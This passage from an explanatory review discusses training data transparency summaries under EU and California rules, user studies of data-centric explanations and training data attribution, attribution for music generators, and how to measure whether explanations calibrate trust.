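| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The template asks whether Microsoft used public data, but the Phi-4 document states only that the company follows the laws on personal information. In March 2026, the same three authors argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small teams can publish a good summary, well-funded companies can too.

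The scores measure how well a developer completed the template, not how much a reader learns about the data. Bria's summary scored highly partly because the company reported using only licensed data, and the template requires little detail about such data. Bielik is a fine-tuned Mistral model, so a reader would also need a summary from Mistral, but the researchers found none.

### California's disclosure law

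California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems for public use in the state to post online information about their training data. According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), the aim is to let consumers compare systems and judge how much to trust them.

California's AB 2013 lists 12 categories of information but requires only a "high-level" summary. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published documents by the deadline, according to a legal update on Mondaq, while xAI sued to challenge the law's constitutionality.

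The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's document as a short summary that touches on each of the 12 categories, and Anthropic's as more structured. Both use broad descriptions and omit details of specific datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The companies met California's deadline even though the law sets no specific penalty, but the search that January found no European summaries from them. A likely reason is that California lets them reveal less than Europe does.

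### What a summary can explain

Summaries like these can help explain a model's general tendencies. For example, a summary that gave the proportion of each language could help a reader guess why R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. SpeakLeash's summary describes Polish and EU legal and administrative text, which might explain an official tone in Bielik's answers. To test either idea, someone would still have to change the data and retrain the model.

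A complete and accurate summary could also rule out some explanations. If a company truthfully states that it used no customer conversations, an output that resembles one must have another origin. But outsiders cannot confirm such a statement without access to the data.

A summary of this kind can't explain an individual output, because it describes whole collections and not the documents in them. More detail about each source might not help. If the hospital published how many letters came from each clinic and how many patients had each disease, the doctor still couldn't tell that most of the cancer centre's letters concerned lymphoma. She would need the number of letters for each combination of clinic and disease. Somebody would have to search the letters to find the letterhead shortcut.

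## How people use explanations based on training data

Even an accurate description of training data is useful only if readers draw the right conclusions from it. Researchers have tested this mainly with systems that classify or score inputs, so most of the results apply only indirectly to models that write text or music.

### Describing a dataset to the people it affects

In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, a document that answers standard questions about why the data exists, what it contains, how its creators gathered it, what it is suitable for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. Datasheets were meant for developers choosing data for a system. *Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) adapted the idea for people who use the finished system.

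One prototype for explaining training data opened on a menu of five topics: how the data was collected, the demographics of the people in it, recommended uses, potential problems, and general information. Each topic expanded into questions and answers. For a system that recognises facial expressions, a user could learn that the dataset held 13,233 images of 5,749 people, and that an operator had labelled each expression by looking at the face and the context of the photograph.

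Anik and Bunt first showed 17 people an early version of their explanations and interviewed them. Participants understood the answers about who had created, funded and maintained the dataset but did not find them very useful, so the researchers removed those three questions. Two participants with machine learning expertise worried that the public would not understand the explanations. One of them also thought that a list of problems would lead people to complain about a system whether or not it was fair.

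The main study had 27 participants. Nine had experience of machine learning, eight had a background in computing or engineering but no such experience, and ten had neither. Each person read about four imaginary systems and explored an explanation of each system's training data. The explanations for a bail system and a facial expression system revealed obvious problems, such as small samples and an uneven mix of genders and races. Those for a university admissions system and a speaker identification system described fairly balanced data.

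After each explanation, participants filled in a questionnaire. The table gives their median scores.

| Measure and range | Balanced data | Data with problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (6–42) | 31.0 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system (4–28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Fairness of the training (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Comfort with the system (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Explanation gave an idea of the data (1–7) | 6.0 | 6.0 |

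The first four differences were statistically significant. Participants found the explanations equally informative in both cases, so they did not seem to rate an explanation lower for revealing problems with the data. Even when the data had obvious problems, median trust stayed above 24, the midpoint of the scale.

The study can't establish that the described data caused the whole difference, because the problems always appeared with the same two systems. People may distrust an algorithm that recommends bail more than one that recognises voices, whatever data it learned from. Giving half the participants a balanced dataset for the bail system would have separated the two effects. The study also had no group without explanations, so we don't know whether the explanations raised or lowered trust overall.

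The interviews are better evidence that the content of the explanations mattered. Twenty-two of the 27 participants said it affected their trust, and 18 of the 27 named the demographic information as the most influential part. One noticed that most applicants in the admissions data were from Canada and expected the system to favour Canadian students. The other five trusted the systems more merely because they came with an explanation. This is worrying because a company could earn that trust by describing a bad dataset.

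Participants made other questionable inferences. One had assumed that a clever algorithm processed the data, and lost confidence after reading that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had helped. But using human workers is not in itself a sign of poor data, and their labels may well be better than an algorithm's.

Most participants (21 of 27) said the explanations helped them judge whether a system was fair. Six thought the explanations were not enough, and three of those, all experts, wanted to know which factors the system used in its decisions. They were right to ask, because a doctor could learn nothing about the letterhead from balanced figures for age and sex in the hospital's letters. A doctor who trusted the chatbot more after reading those figures would have been misled, even though the figures were accurate.

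There was little support for some experts' fear that the explanations would confuse ordinary users. Four of the nine experts in the main study thought the explanations would be more useful to people with training like theirs, but none of the other 18 participants expressed that concern. The one person who reported some difficulty attributed it to English not being their first language. However, people can find an explanation easy to understand and still draw the wrong conclusions from it, and the study did not test participants' conclusions.

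### What developers and users want from attribution

Unlike a description of a whole dataset, training data attribution explains a particular output by naming the training examples behind it. For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people about such explanations. All ten worked with machine learning, in fields such as health care, recruitment and autonomous vehicles. Six developed predictive models, and four used finished systems. Three of these users worked with chatbots, and the fourth was a doctor who used a model to support diagnosis. None of the ten was familiar with training data attribution.

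The developers liked explanations based on training data because they spent much of their time on data. They typically used a standard model and looked for faults in its training data, such as wrong labels, missing entries, or dates that software had read as integers. One developer thought attribution could save time by pointing to the faulty examples. Another doubted that a single example from a large dataset would explain much and wanted to see relevant collections of data.

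The users' main problem was deciding when to trust the system. One chatbot user said they couldn't judge replies about unfamiliar subjects. Chatbot users were interested in training examples that added information about their request or helped them ask better questions. Neither use requires the example to have influenced the reply, so a relevant search result or a well-phrased question from a tutorial would work as well.

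The doctor wanted to see similar cases to help judge whether to trust a prediction, but had little time to look at explanations and called back-and-forth interaction with the system "absolutely unrealistic". The doctor had also used heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a scan that affected a prediction. One heatmap highlighted an area at the base of the lungs for a prediction of atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), but did not explain why the model predicted that rather than fluid around the lung.

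A list of training scans that supported the first diagnosis would have the same weakness, since those scans might support the second just as strongly. The contrast Sindlinger and colleagues used for grammar comes closer to answering the doctor's question, because it favours examples that helped the model choose between two answers. Nobody has tested whether doctors would find such a list helpful.

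Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, drew a firmer conclusion from the same ten interviews. They describe training data as generally uninteresting to users and attribution as better suited to developers, whereas the 2023 paper emphasised that users were open to the idea. Four users, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, are too few to settle the question. They also reacted to a description, not a working tool that might have saved them time.

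The researchers then surveyed 31 model developers. Each person used a mock-up of a debugging tool for two imaginary products, one that identified birds and one that scored credit applications. After seeing a mistake by the model, they chose which information about the training data would best help them understand it. They could adjust three settings:

- **The change to the training data:** removing examples, changing their labels, or giving them ten times the weight.
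- **The measure of the effect:** the model's loss, the probability of the right answer, or the probability of the answer the model gave.
- **The number of examples:** from one to ten.

The usual definition of attribution corresponds to removal, loss and one example. Nguyen and colleagues found no significant preference for removal or for loss. They measured how much the choices varied with normalised entropy:

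normalised entropy = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ k

Here p is the share of people choosing an option and k is the number of options. The result is 0 if everyone chooses the same option and 1 if the choices are evenly split. It was above 0.8 for both the change and the measure. The change people preferred depended on what they thought had gone wrong. For example, a developer who suspects a wrong label has more reason to ask about the effect of correcting it than the effect of deleting the example.

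Developers showed a significant preference for seeing ten examples. This fits the evidence that single examples matter little in large datasets, but ten was also the maximum, and participants gave up nothing by asking for more. The survey found no significant preference on the other two settings, but with only 31 participants it could easily have missed a moderate one. The choices also show only what developers expected to be useful, since nobody had to repair a model with the information.

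### Letting people change the data

A stronger test is to let people act on an explanation and see whether the model improves. In *EXMOS* (2024), Bhattacharya and colleagues did this with 70 healthcare experts in a quantitative study and 30 in a qualitative one. The experts adjusted a predictive model's training data using explanations of the data, the model, or both. Explanations of the model alone gave them too little guidance on what to adjust. Explanations of the data helped them understand how the system had changed after their adjustments, and having both types was most effective.

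These results support the experts in Anik and Bunt's study who wanted to know about decision factors as well as data. In the hospital's case, a chart of the letters might show that the cancer centre's letterhead usually appears with lymphoma, but it would not establish that the chatbot relied on that pattern. Testing the chatbot might show that removing the letterhead changes its suggestion, though the hospital would not know from that test alone which letters to add.

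The approach is harder to apply to large generative models. Healthcare experts can judge records in their own field, but nobody can review the trillions of words used to train a commercial chatbot. The approach is more realistic for a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples.

### Similar songs and influential songs

Studies of music generators come closer to showing how people use explanations of generated work. In *AI-tribution* (2026), 26 users of a music generator, including musicians, media makers and listeners, saw the training songs most similar to its output. OLMoTrace does something comparable for text, but it looks for exact matches in the training data.

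As with OLMoTrace's matches, a similar song isn't necessarily a source, but people can easily mistake it for one. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which a computer's similarity rankings largely agreed with human listeners' judgments. This is good evidence that the computer measures resemblance well, but it also means that a listener will probably hear the likeness and find the explanation convincing, even if the generator would have produced the same melody without that song.

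Replacing similarity with estimated influence would not necessarily help users. According to *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026), earlier studies found that a few training items ranked as the most influential for almost every output. Someone who asked for a lullaby and then a drum solo might see much the same list twice. The paper therefore divides each influence score into three parts:

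- **Global:** the item's influence on the trained model as a whole.
- **Group:** its influence on a cluster of related outputs.
- **Specific:** its influence on a single output.

The global and group parts were never negligible across several music generators and attribution methods. A user who wants to know why one piece sounds as it does would presumably care most about the specific part. The global part could help explain what the generator tends to produce.

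Dividing the scores also matters for payment. *Computational Copyright* (2023) proposes using data attribution to share a music platform's revenue with copyright holders. If a platform used the undivided scores, the owners of a few recurring songs would receive part of every payment, regardless of what the generator had produced. That might be fair if the generator depends on those songs for everything it makes, but *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* warns that a song's repeated appearance at the top of the rankings can reflect the scoring method instead. Removing the recurring songs and retraining the generator would test which explanation is right, which dividing the scores can't do.

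Similarity is still the right thing to show for some purposes. A media maker who wants to avoid releasing a near-copy of an existing song needs to know which songs the new piece resembles, and copyright analysis also compares the works themselves. A list of similar songs becomes misleading when its label suggests that the generated piece came from them.

### Whether trust becomes more accurate

Trust is well calibrated when people rely on a system's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Anik and Bunt's questionnaire could not measure this because the imaginary systems it described produced no outputs. Anik and Bunt acknowledge that they collected opinions, not data on behaviour, and that decisions in an imaginary scenario lack real consequences. The study in which people rated reasoning traces also relied on opinions.

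An invented example shows why a change in average trust is not enough. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives doctors equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions. Without an explanation, the doctors accept 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones.

| Explanation shown | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 65% |
| A general description of the data | 70% | 40% | 65% |
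| The letters behind the suggestion | 90% | 30% | 80% |

In this example, both kinds of explanation make doctors accept fewer suggestions, and a questionnaire might record a similar fall in trust for both. But the general description makes doctors more cautious about every suggestion, while the letters help them identify the wrong ones. Wen and colleagues used a similar measure when they counted how many wrong answers evaluators accepted, though they were testing persuasive arguments, not explanations based on data.

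A study of this kind would also need a group of doctors who saw randomly chosen letters, because reading any letters might prompt a doctor to slow down and reconsider the patient's symptoms. If random letters improved decisions as much as influential ones did, the benefit would have come from the extra thought, and the hospital would not need an attribution method to get it.
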